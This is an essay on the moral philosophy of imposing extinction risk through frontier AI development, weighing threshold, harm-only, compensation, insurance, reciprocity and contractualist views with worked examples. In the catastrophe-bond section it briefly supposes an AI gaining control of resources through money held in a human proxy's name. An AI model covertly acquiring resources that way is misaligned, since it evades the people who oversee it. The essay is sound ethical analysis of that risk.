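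Dennis McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, attributes a similar problem to the philosopher David Lewis. In this problem, called "repeated non-offenses", someone takes a series of permitted risks that together put one person in great danger. For a single company, the sensible solution is to count the risks together. A developer that uses the income from one model to train the next is following one plan, and it shouldn't be able to make that plan permissible by dividing it into more releases. Counting only releases would also leave out the danger from models the developer runs internally.

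Cases with several companies are harder. If the threshold is 1% and each of seven developers runs an independent risk of 0.9%, all seven are below it, yet everyone faces a risk of about 6%. McKerlie calls such cases "conspiracies", though the people involved need not have agreed on anything. He observes that a rights theory applies to particular actions by particular people, and nobody runs the whole AI race. Thomson imagines two people who each pour poison into a lake, in amounts too small to kill the fish on their own. If they pour at the same time, she says, they jointly cause the deaths, but neither does so individually. The example fits AI only partly, since one company's system could kill everyone without help from the others.

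Thomson's example of the log suggests a better approach. She thinks throwing the log onto the road is wrong chiefly because the law forbids it, and that the law forbids it partly because the danger would rise dramatically if everyone were free to dump debris there. A government could likewise limit the total risk from all developers and give each a share. A developer that exceeded its share would then act wrongly even if the risk it imposed was below the threshold. Until such a law exists, though, a threshold for each developer protects people much better from any one developer than from all of them together.

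### When nobody knows *p*

On the risk-right view, any risk above zero infringes everyone's rights, so not knowing *p* affects only whether the developer can justify the infringement. Not knowing *p* seems to be a bigger problem for the threshold view, because if nobody knows *p*, nobody knows whether it is above the threshold.

A person who is unsure about *p* can still work out how likely she should think the project is to kill her. Suppose she gives a 90% chance to *p* being one in a million and a 10% chance to its being 10%. Her overall risk is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1%, almost all of it from the chance that the pessimists are right. To bring it below 0.01%, she would have to give the higher figure less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct. Given how much experts disagree, few people could honestly claim to be that sure. LeCun might be, and he would say that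 guesses without good evidence deserve almost no weight.

Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have after investigating with due care, so a developer can't use its own failure to investigate as an excuse. He adds that the person imposing a risk must describe it in its gravest form. In his example, this means considering the danger to coal miners rather than the lower average danger to everyone in coal country. Simons asks whether this extends to the even higher danger to inattentive miners. For AI, if the gravest description meant the highest estimate anyone had made, a single pessimist could stop any project. Weighing the estimates by the evidence for them avoids this problem, but the developer still needs good reason to think that *p* is low, and the claim that nobody can know *p* doesn't provide one.

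## The view that only harm infringes rights, and the duty to compensate

Some philosophers avoid choosing a threshold by denying that people have a right against risk at all. On this harm-only view, people have rights not to be killed, injured or robbed, but someone who risks doing these things to them infringes a right only if the harm occurs. The view implies that the man who fired the empty chamber at the sleeping stranger behaved appallingly but infringed none of the stranger's rights.

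Suppose an AI developer goes ahead with a project that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Oddly, this view implies that no living person will ever have a complaint that the developer infringed her rights. If everyone survives, the developer has infringed nobody's rights. If everyone dies, the developer has infringed the rights of 8.2 billion people, but nobody is left to make a claim.

Defenders of the view can reply that an act may be wrong without wronging anyone. In *Risky Killing*, Seth Lazar (2017) calls an act objectively wrongful if it is wrong given all the facts, and evidentially wrongful if it is wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. A developer who recklessly risked a catastrophe that did not happen would have acted wrongly only in the evidential sense. The people it endangered could condemn it, as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, but it would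 not owe them compensation for infringing their rights.

### Discounting the rule against killing

A developer has to decide before anyone knows how the project will turn out. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar observes that deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, have been slow to discuss uncertainty. He suspects that decision theory seems too consequentialist to them, but argues that its basic principles shouldn't deter them. They can treat a person's right to life as a very weighty reason against killing her, and multiply that weight by the probability that the act will kill her. Someone driving to the shops then has only a weak reason of this kind to stay at home, while a developer at *p* = 10% has an enormous one to stop.

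In *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, Lazar (2019) distinguishes discounting verdicts from discounting reasons. Someone who discounts verdicts works out how wrong an act would be in each possible outcome and chooses the act with the least expected wrongness. If no one is owed superintelligence, a developer who refrains from building it certainly does nothing wrong, so this method forbids building at any *p* above zero. It also forbids driving for pleasure, because driving might kill someone and staying home wrongs no one. Someone who discounts reasons counts the benefits as well. If *w* is the weight of the reason against killing everyone and *b* is the weight of the benefits of success, the developer may proceed when (1 − *p*)*b* is at least *pw*.

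McCarthy's risk-right view leads to the same kind of comparison. A harm-only theorist and a risk-right theorist can therefore give a developer the same advice before it acts, and disagree only about what the developer owes the people it put at risk if the risk does not result in harm.

Lazar also thinks the size of the risk affects how badly a killer treats her victim. In his example, a demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that anyone was there. In another, she had heard a voice, possibly from a television, and put the chance at 80%. Lazar argues that Allie is not only more to blame in the second version but also wrongs Bruce more gravely. By going ahead at 80%, she shows that she values sparing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. Going ahead at 1%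 shows only that she values it at no more than 100 times the profit.

The same calculation applies to a developer. If it expects a trillion dollars of profit and cares about nothing else, proceeding at *p* = 1% implies that it values all human lives at no more than 100 trillion dollars, or about 12,000 dollars each. At *p* = one in a million, the limit rises to about 122 million dollars each, which is hardly insulting. The limits would be higher for a developer that also hopes to cure diseases. Lazar is not a strict harm-only theorist. He thinks a risk damages a person's security because it leaves her survival to luck, but he treats this as a further harm and does not insist on a separate right.

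Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* rejects the alternative of a cut-off probability above which the rule against killing applies in full. The best-known objection to cut-offs comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can stop him only by shooting him, but doesn't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose the rule is never to shoot someone who has more than a 5% chance of being innocent. If there are two such skiers, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, the rule allows the bystander to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or nearly 8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

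Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that people who hold absolute rules can't solve the problem of risk by setting the probability at which a rule applies at either extreme. If a rule forbids any act that has some chance of breaking it, it forbids almost everything. For instance, any act might break a promise the person has forgotten. If a rule forbids only acts that are certain to break it, it will almost never apply.

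Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that rights protect individual people, not pairs of people. Each skier can complain only about his own 4% chance of being shot while innocent, so the bystander may shoot both. This is a good answer for the skiers, but it doesn't defend a cut-off for AI, because successive releases endanger the same people.

Discounting reasons without a cut-off avoids this inconsistency, since the reasons against two releases add up much as the risks do. The drawback is that a developer may proceed at any *p* short of certainty if *b* is large enough.

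### Nozick on paying for risk

If only harm infringes rights, one obvious policy is to let people take risks and make them pay for any damage. Nozick examines this policy in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her and asks whether others may cross it without her permission if they compensate her. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves her no worse off than if they had not crossed it.

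One problem is that a person who takes something and compensates the owner can keep the whole gain from the exchange. If Carla would pay up to 1,000 dollars for Dan's bicycle and Dan would sell it for as little as 600, they can both gain from a sale. If Carla just takes it and pays him 600, she keeps the entire gain. Another problem is that allowing attacks with compensation would make people afraid. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm in a fall and collected 2,000 dollars may think him lucky. But if a stranger tells her that he may break her arm next month and will pay her 2,000 dollars if he does, she will spend the month afraid. Under a system that allowed this, people who were never attacked would be afraid too, and no attacker would owe them compensation for their fear. Nozick adds that some injuries may be beyond compensation. A system that allowed such injuries only if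 the victim was compensated would forbid them in practice, because nobody could meet that condition.

He still does not want to prohibit every crossing that lacks prior consent. Sometimes consent cannot be obtained, because nobody can find out beforehand who the victim will be or because the victim is in a monastery under a vow of silence. If the act is very beneficial, frightens nobody and would cost too much to negotiate in advance, compensating the victim afterwards may be acceptable. He admits he has no precise principle for how beneficial the act must be.

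AI fits this exception badly. The developer knows exactly who the victims would be, although asking them all for permission would be expensive. Many people are also already afraid. But Nozick notes that an act may stop being frightening if the harm is improbable enough, which could help a developer whose risk of causing the harm is one in a million.

He considers three policies for acts that might cross a boundary. Society can forbid the act and punish it even if it turns out harmless, allow it if the agent compensates those who are actually harmed, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone exposed to the risk. He doubts that believers in natural rights have a principled way to say which probabilities are too high. They can't set a minimum expected harm, for example, because they think stealing even a penny violates a right.

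Death makes compensating only the victims especially difficult. As a partial remedy, Nozick suggests that the person who causes a death could owe money to the victim's estate, and that people could sell their claims to this money while alive. Suppose the factory in the running example owes 10 million dollars for each death. At a risk of one in a million, each person could sell her claim for up to 10 dollars, and the factory would eventually pay about 82 billion dollars for some 8,200 deaths.

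The same claim against an AI developer would be worthless. It would fall due only if everyone died, and then there would be no estate or investor to collect the money, no court to enforce the claim and no developer to pay it. An insurance company could sell extinction cover for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay. A duty to compensate after the harm therefore costs the developer nothing, since it would owe nothing if the project succeeded and couldn't pay if everyone died. The remaining options are to forbid the project, perhaps by a court order before any harm occurs, or to make the developer pay beforehand.

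Nozick thinks people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban puts him at a disadvantage compared with nearly everyone else, so those whom the ban makes safer should pay for his taxis. But people owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using a very dangerous but efficient process. A frontier AI developer looks most like the manufacturer. It could object that it is only running a business, as others are free to do, and Nozick concedes that such classifications are hard to make precise. He answers that a manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other good ones is not at a special disadvantage, even if his competitors' most profitable options happen to be safe. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of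 Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that the larger theory behind these ideas fails at every step, but the fact that the dead cannot be compensated does not depend on that theory.

### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, proposed making developers pay beforehand for what he called "apocalypse insurance". He thinks a company that keeps the profits of a gamble and leaves other people to bear the losses is committing a kind of theft. In his view, the company should have to buy the right to impose the risk by immediately paying everyone it endangers, and should stop if it can't afford to. Soares argues that even a strict libertarian could accept this, because it treats people as entitled to charge for risks to their lives. His proposal is a version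 of Nozick's policy of compensating everyone exposed to a risk.

Calculating the compensation requires putting a price on small risks of death, for which economists use the value of a statistical life. If workers each accept an extra 1,000 dollars for a job with an additional one-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them together accept 10 million dollars for one expected death. The table applies that figure to the AI project and compares the total with world output, about 120 trillion dollars a year.

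| *p* | Payment per person | Total | Equivalent in world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10 dollars | 82 billion dollars | About six hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 dollars | 8.2 trillion dollars | About 25 days |
| 1% | 100,000 dollars | 820 trillion dollars | Nearly seven years |

A very large company could raise 82 billion dollars, but no company could raise 8.2 trillion, and if the risk were 1%, the whole world could not pay the compensation before the project began. Ten million dollars per life is also a figure for rich countries. Scaling it in proportion to income would bring the world average closer to 2 million dollars and reduce the totals to about a fifth. But the developer would then pay a poor farmer much less than a banker for the same danger, which is hard to defend if both have the same right to life.

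The table assumes that the price rises in proportion to the risk, which is only roughly true when the risk is small. Someone who sells a large part of her chance of survival is less likely to be alive to enjoy the money, and each additional dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Suppose she expects to spend *W* = 2 million dollars over the rest of her life, and her well-being has the curvature γ = 2 from Jones's model, which puts a ceiling on what money can do for her. Let *u* be the well-being she gets from a given amount of spending, with death counted as zero. She accepts a payment *m* if (1 − *p*)*u*(*W* + *m*) is at least *u*(*W*). If *V* is the 10 million dollars at which she values small risks, the lowest payment she will accept is

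*m* = *pV* / (1 − *p*/*p*\*), where *p*\* = *W*/(*W* + *V*).

Here *p*\* is one sixth. At a risk of 1% she wants about 106,000 dollars, close to the table's 100,000. At 10% she wants 2.5 million, compared with the table's 1 million, and at one sixth or above no amount is enough. Jones's fuller model gave a limit of 7.1% for the same curvature, even with infinite consumption. Extinction also removes one reason people ordinarily accept danger money. A miner who dies at work can leave his savings to his children, but in an AI catastrophe his children would die as well.

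Several objections to apocalypse insurance concern who would set the price. Nobody knows *p*, and the bill at 10% is 100,000 times the bill at one in a million. An official who chose between those figures would in effect decide whether the project went ahead, and libertarians distrust that kind of discretion. The bill also depends on the value placed on the world. One critic valued the world at twenty years of its output, took a 0.38% risk of extinction from a forecasting tournament and spread the payments to 2100, which gave a bill of roughly 100 billion dollars a year. Valuing each life at 10 million dollars instead would raise it to about 4 trillion dollars a year.

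Some people would refuse any price. A person with 50 million dollars may have no use for more money but strong reasons to stay alive. If each person may set her own price, one such refusal is enough to stop the project. If an official sets the price for her, she hasn't agreed to the sale, and her payment is closer to compensation for a compulsory purchase.

Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of what their AI might earn, which critics see as a loophole. A company could promise humanity 91% of the resources of space instead of 90%, claim that the extra 1% is worth more than any insurance premium, and carry on as before. It might also count future cures as payment in kind. If the scheme allows neither, it could prohibit a project with a tiny chance of disaster and a 99% chance of utopia only because nobody has enough cash today.

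Some libertarians would deny that the developer owes anything. The economist Murray Rothbard held that a threat must be direct and immediate to count as aggression, and a possible future catastrophe is neither. His view is close to the harm-only view and has the same odd consequence when the first harm kills everyone. Soares accepts many of the practical difficulties. He doubts that the world could run such a scheme, and in practice wants governments to enforce a shutdown.

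### Liability and catastrophe bonds

Courts could at least make developers pay for disasters that people survive. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law Center, proposes holding developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI systems, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would also let courts award additional damages when an AI system causes a smaller disaster that could easily have been much worse. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Pistillo et al., 2024), which Weil co-wrote, suggests considering lighter rules for products that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars, and strengthening liability elsewhere.

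The additional damages could replace a payment that nobody could collect. Suppose a project has a probability *q* of causing a disaster that people survive and a probability *p* of killing everyone, and let *H* be the value of all the lives at stake. If the court adds *pH*/*q* to the damages for the smaller disaster, the developer's expected additional payment is *q* × *pH*/*q* = *pH*, the same as the bill for apocalypse insurance. With *p* at one in a million and *q* at 10%, the addition is $820 billion. With *q* at 1%, it is $8.2 trillion, far more than any company has. The developer also never pays it if the first serious failure kills everyone. The money goes to whoever wins the lawsuit, so the charge deters developers without compensating most of the people they put at risk.

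A company that can't pay for the damage it causes is called judgment-proof, and compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can make an industry safer by inspecting their customers and charging more for risky conduct. Insurance can also make customers careless, so it improves safety only if the inspections reduce risk by more than the carelessness adds. Trout thinks insurance is most likely to improve safety in the case of catastrophic accidents. He recommends requiring only a few large developers to insure, and only against such accidents, with one specialised insurer. Preferably they would own it jointly, and no developer could use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. Benjamin Gil Friedman, writing for Lawfare, proposes that when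 a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, frontier developers share the remaining liability, which would give them a reason to watch each other.

Ordinary insurers are reluctant to cover rare disasters that could bankrupt them. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that developers use catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return for leaving it there. If a specified disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. The yearly payment would be higher for developers that independent assessors judged less safe.

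Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year and add four to six times that amount to attract investors, so developers would together pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five developers each paid about 10 million dollars a year, the fund could hold roughly 350 to 500 million dollars, and Reti and Weil think the market might later grow to between 3 and 5 billion. At 10 million dollars a life, 500 million would cover 50 deaths and 5 billion would cover 500. They expect the pressure to act more safely to make extinction less likely too, though they do not claim that the bonds could compensate anyone for it.

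The contract would have to specify what releases the money. They consider court judgments, which are accurate but slow, and measurable events, such as an AI gaining control of resources above a set amount. A reader of AI Frontiers' newsletter objected that an AI might control money held in the name of a human who follows its instructions, so even this event could be hard to identify.

Reti and Weil add that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Bond prices could reveal the risk of a cyberattack that destroys a power grid, but not the risk of extinction, because an investor who expects to lose everything in an extinction whether or not she owns the bond has no reason to demand a higher return for that risk.

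## Reciprocity and mutual benefit

A woman who drives to work slightly endangers every other driver on the road and pays them nothing for it. But they endanger her too, and all of them get to drive. Some philosophers and lawyers think this exchange is what makes driving permissible. If they are right, a frontier AI developer also has to offer the people it endangers a fair exchange, even if it can show that its risk is small or that the total gains exceed the total losses.

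### Pilots and the people below

The legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that the victim of a risky activity has a right to compensation only if the risk was nonreciprocal, meaning "greater in degree and different in order" from any risk the victim created for the person who caused the injury. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither owes the other anything unless one flew carelessly. A pilot whose plane falls on a house does owe the owner, because the house posed no risk to the plane. The test rests on the principle that each person has a right to as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traced this approach to Kant and contrasted it with a utilitarian one, which lets people impose any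 risk that benefits society on balance.

The result depends on what others nearby are doing. In an English case, a landowner filled a new reservoir, and the water broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The courts made the landowner pay. Fletcher thinks the courts would have decided differently in textile country, where many landowners had mills and reservoirs of their own.

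Hardly anyone runs anything like a frontier AI project. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. If each death were one person's fault, the average person would impose about a one-in-a-trillion risk of death on any given stranger over 60 years on the roads. An AI project at *p* = one in a million imposes about a million times that risk. Even if 5,000 employees shared the responsibility equally, each would impose nearly 200 times as much risk as the average road user.

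For Fletcher, whether a risk is reciprocal depends on who creates the danger. He therefore counts the risk from a pilot whose plane hits a house as nonreciprocal, even though the pilot would die too. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose staff would die in the catastrophe. Two rival developers, however, endanger each other, like two pilots in the same sky, and may have no complaint against each other.

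Fletcher excuses people who could not have known about a risk, such as a man who sounded his horn in fog to warn a tug and unknowingly imitated the signal its captain was waiting for. Developers who have published warnings about their own technology can't use that excuse. He thinks victims of unequal risk are entitled to compensation, which he calls a surrogate for equal security, but are not entitled to stop the activity, since society may need some people to bear more risk than others. This remedy fits AI badly because nobody could pay compensation after an extinction.

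Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to care about reciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Suppose hikers ignore warning signs and camp in a quarry on a day when the owner is blasting. The hikers don't endanger the owner, but they could easily have camped elsewhere. With AI, avoidability counts against the developer, who can decline to build the system, whereas the farmer has nowhere else to go. The developer's strongest argument would be that the farmer benefits from the system.

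### From total benefit to fair exchange

Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that whether a person's right not to be exposed to risk can be overridden depends largely on who benefits. A greater total benefit is not enough, because that standard would let some people profit by endangering others. He gives the example of a polluting Swedish factory whose neighbours bear all the health risk and receive little of the income. But requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since people in Stockholm gain nothing from a stranger's car trip that puts them at risk.

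Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. Everyone may drive because everyone gains from a system in which all may drive. People can also exchange different risks. Each of two factories may endanger neighbours who never use its product if those neighbours use the other factory's product. But mutual benefit alone would also allow a society to give a lower class all the dangerous jobs and leave it only slightly better off than it would be outside society. To rule this out, Hansson also requires that a person's exposure to risk be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

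AI can meet this condition more easily than Fletcher's, because this one doesn't require the farmer to endanger the developer. The danger is also spread unusually evenly, since everyone faces the same *p*. In another of Hansson's examples, a manager can stop a gas leak by sending in a repairman who has a 90% chance of dying, or can release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still do it to avoid being unfair to the repairman. An AI project singles out nobody in this way, so any unfairness has to come from who gains and who decides.

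Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and he doesn't say how large a system to consider. A developer could argue that the farmer has vaccines, fertilizer and a telephone because society lets people take technological risks, and that AI is one more part of that system. But if all of modern technology counts as a single system, someone could add a pointless hazard and still satisfy the rule, as long as the farmer remained better off than her ancestors. It makes more sense to compare her prospects with and without frontier AI.

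### What the farmer stands to gain

In *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), Hansson distinguishes two ways of comparing risks with benefits. Conventional risk analysis compares the total risks and benefits across everyone. Ethical reviews of clinical trials require that the benefits to each participant outweigh the risks to that participant. Bostrom's model of average life expectancy uses the first method, but his main argument also has a version that considers each person separately.

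Because everyone is mortal, almost anyone, rich or poor, could use a longer life. When *p* is low, success would only have to add a little to the farmer's life for the project to raise her life expectancy. If she has L₀ years left, it would have to add more than *p*L₀/(1 − *p*) years on average. With 40 years left, that is about five months at *p* = 1%, 35 hours at 0.01% and 21 minutes at one in a million. A single new antibiotic might add 21 minutes to her life expectancy. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom notes that people there have somewhat fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so they would need even less extra life.

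All this assumes that the benefits reach her. Suppose success would add 20 years to the life of anyone who gets a new treatment, and she has a probability *a* of getting it. She breaks even when the risk *p* is 20*a*/(40 + 20*a*). If *a* is 100%, this gives Bostrom's limit of 33%. If *a* is 10%, the limit is just under 5%. If *a* is 1%, it is 0.5%, so even a 1% risk would lower her life expectancy. If she has no chance of benefiting, any risk would lower it.

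She can take little reassurance from who uses and profits from AI now. More than two billion people were still offline in 2025 and could not use a chatbot. The leading developers are American and Chinese companies, and their profits go mainly to their investors and staff. Revenue is a poor measure of benefit, though. Subscribers presumably get more from a product than they pay for it, and a person who never goes online could still receive a vaccine that AI helped design. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profit and glory, but he leaves these questions outside his paper. If the farmer gained a few years of life and the investors gained centuries, the exchange might still fail Hansson's requirement of fairness.

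The farmer's gains are also less secure than a driver's. Drivers benefit every day, at the same time as they run the risk. The neighbours of Hansson's two factories can also see whether they are getting the goods, and can demand that the factory near them close if the supply stops. With AI, the farmer bears the risk first. The benefits come later, if whoever controls the system decides to share them, and by then the developer no longer needs anything from her.

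### Twenty-five and eighty

Even if everyone had equal access to the treatments, people would still stake different amounts. Suppose a woman of 25 has 55 years left and a man of 80 has nine (round numbers, for illustration). At *p* = 1%, she stakes about 200 days of expected life and he stakes about 33. The table gives their life expectancies under some possible bets. Its last row assumes that a 25-year-old has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten years and an 80-year-old has a 40% chance.

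| | Aged 25 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 55 years | 9 years |
| Launch now at 10% risk; success adds 5 years | 54 years | 12.6 years |
| Launch now at 10% risk; success gives 1,400 years | 1,260 years | 1,260 years |
| Launch in ten years at 1% risk; success gives 1,400 years | 1,382 years | 561 years |

If success adds five years, a 10% risk is a bad bet for her and a good one for him. If it gives 1,400 years, both do far better than they would without superintelligence, but they disagree about when to launch, because she gains 122 years by waiting and he loses about 700. If ten years of research could eliminate the risk, she should wait whenever *p* is above about 0.3%, while he should wait only if it is above about 60%, so they would still disagree at 1%. At the running example's two lower values of *p*, both should want to launch immediately.

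Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist. He argues that priority for the worse off favours speed, but this depends on who counts as worse off. If having already lived a long time makes a person better off, the young have the stronger claim. Bostrom rejects that idea with the example of a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doubts that the ten-year-old has a better claim to it just for being younger.

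He also considers the view that about seventy years is a full life, which would favour much longer delays. He cites against it a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study supports his claim that many old people badly want to go on living. But the man's greater need for the treatment doesn't make an early launch a good bet for the woman, and Hansson's rule requires the system to work to her advantage as well as his.

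Whether an early launch benefits the young woman depends on the alternative. Launching now at a 10% risk is much better for her than never launching, but worse than waiting ten years. Since she can wait, a developer can't justify launching now by comparing it only with never launching, though developers will naturally prefer that comparison. Similarly, a surgeon who operates after a sleepless night can't excuse himself by saying that the operation was better than none if the patient could safely have waited until morning. The old man probably can't wait, so in his case the comparison with never launching is a good justification.

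### Sharing the gains and the decision

Hansson's later book *The Ethics of Risk* discusses justice together with equal influence in its chapter on fair exchanges of risk. Drivers in a democracy have some influence over the risks they face, because they can vote for the people who set speed limits and decide who gets a licence. A farmer in Malawi has no vote on when a company in California launches a model. This makes the exchange less reliable, since the people who control the launch also decide how much risk she bears and whether she gets the treatments.

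Benefit-sharing would help her mainly by improving her access to the gains. Before launch, a developer could bind itself to supply any treatments at cost in every country, which would raise *a*. This commitment could be hard to enforce, because a company that controlled a superintelligence might be stronger than any court. The developer could provide part of the benefit in advance by putting its shares in a trust for everyone alive. But if the company were worth a trillion dollars, each person's stake would be worth about 122 dollars, so most of what she could hope to gain would still depend on the treatments.

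Public ownership would move profits from investors to citizens, but if the owner is the American government, the farmer in Malawi would still be excluded. Ownership by an international body would come closer to what Hansson requires, if poor countries had real power in it.

Representatives of the people exposed could also vote on whether and when to launch. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so an assembly that mirrored it would have interests closer to those of the 25-year-old and might choose to wait while many old people died. Funding ordinary medical research would make the wait less harsh for them and bring the interests of old and young closer together. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than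 a ten-year wait does now.

None of these reforms would satisfy Fletcher's test, because they would not make the farmer any more dangerous to the developer. They could come much closer to satisfying Hansson's, especially if *p* were one in a million and everyone had a real prospect of treatment. But a man of 70 might still think he has lived long enough and hope only to see his granddaughter grow up. He could have a share in the company and a vote on the launch, but if the others outvoted him, they would be risking his life and hers for another thousand years that he doesn't want.

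## Contractualism and the complaint of each person

The man of 70 can be outvoted on the launch, however much he stands to lose. Under contractualism, the moral theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so a developer would have to be able to justify its project to each person individually, including him. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, an essay on which charities contractualists should support, attributes the theory's appeal to people's wish to be able to justify themselves to others.

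### Objections one at a time

In one of Scanlon's examples, a technician in a television station has touched some exposed wires and is getting painful shocks. A rescuer can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. If enough people are watching, their total annoyance exceeds the technician's pain, but Scanlon thinks the rescuer should still free him.

Scanlon gets this result by restricting which objections count. People may object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, not because it would make the world worse overall, and they can't pool their objections. The rescuer therefore compares the technician's complaint with each viewer's separately, and the technician's is always stronger. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance, so nobody can complain about it. The number of people matters only when the strongest complaints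 are equal. If a rescuer can save either one person from death or two others, he would have the rescuer save the two.

The technician is certain to suffer, whereas the victims of a risky project may never suffer at all. Contractualists disagree about how to treat this difference. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) illustrates the disagreement with a choice between two vaccines for a virus that will otherwise kill a million children. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child, independently of the rest, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

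Frick judges the choice ex ante, by each child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine gives her 8 and the risky one an expected 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would therefore choose the risky vaccine. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so Frick chooses it for all of them. If we instead judge ex post, by how people fare once the outcome is known, we should choose the safe vaccine, because the risky one will almost certainly kill some child, whose complaint is graver than any complaint about a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally judged ex post, but Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's article.

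The ex post approach needs a further rule, because almost everything people do might kill someone. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Suppose a new flight path shortens thousands of passengers' trips by an hour but passes over an island with one inhabitant. If her possible death counts as much as a certain one, planes can never use that path. Some ex post contractualists therefore give each complaint less weight the less likely it is that anyone will have it.

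### Programmes A and B

This discounting has a strange consequence for AI. Suppose programme A, like the pollutant in the running example, gives each of 8.2 billion people an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, while programme B, like the AI project, has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. Each person would otherwise live another 40 years. Either programme would give every survivor an extra month of life, and nobody needs either programme to avoid an early death.

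Ex ante, each person's expected loss under either programme is one millionth of 40 years, or 21 minutes. A month is worth far more than that, so ex ante contractualism allows both.

To measure complaints ex post, let *D* be the number of deaths. Someone can complain of being the first to die if *D* is at least 1, the second if *D* is at least 2, and so on. The complaint of the *k*th person to die is therefore worth 40 years multiplied by the probability that *D* ≥ *k*.

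Under A, at least one person is virtually certain to die, so the first complaint is worth the full 40 years, as are thousands of others. The probability that *D* ≥ *k* is about 99% when *k* is 8,000, about one half at 8,200, and 0.05% at 8,500. Under B, the probability is one in a million for every *k* from 1 to 8.2 billion, because either nobody dies or everybody does. Every complaint against B is therefore worth 21 minutes.

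| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| Gravest complaint ex ante | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Gravest complaint ex post, discounted | 40 years | 21 minutes |
| Ex ante verdict | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ex post verdict | Forbidden | Allowed |

Summing the probability that *D* ≥ *k* over every *k* gives the expected number of deaths, which is 8,200 under both programmes. A and B are therefore equivalent under a theory that adds complaints together, and differ only under one that compares complaints one at a time.

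In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) draws the same contrast in a case about charity. A philanthropist can pay either to treat ten dying patients or to fund AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe for a country of 100 million. The research saves 50 lives on average, but there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Curran concludes that anyone who rejects adding up complaints should treat the ten. If the philanthropist treated them, he would be almost certain that nobody had died as a result. So if he funded the research instead, he could not tell the ten that he had let them die to save others he expected to lose.

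The philanthropist only fails to help, whereas a developer creates the danger, and many people think a complaint against being killed should count for more. But even if it counted a thousand times as much, the complaint against B would rise only to about two weeks, which is still less than the extra month. The complaint against A would also grow a thousandfold.

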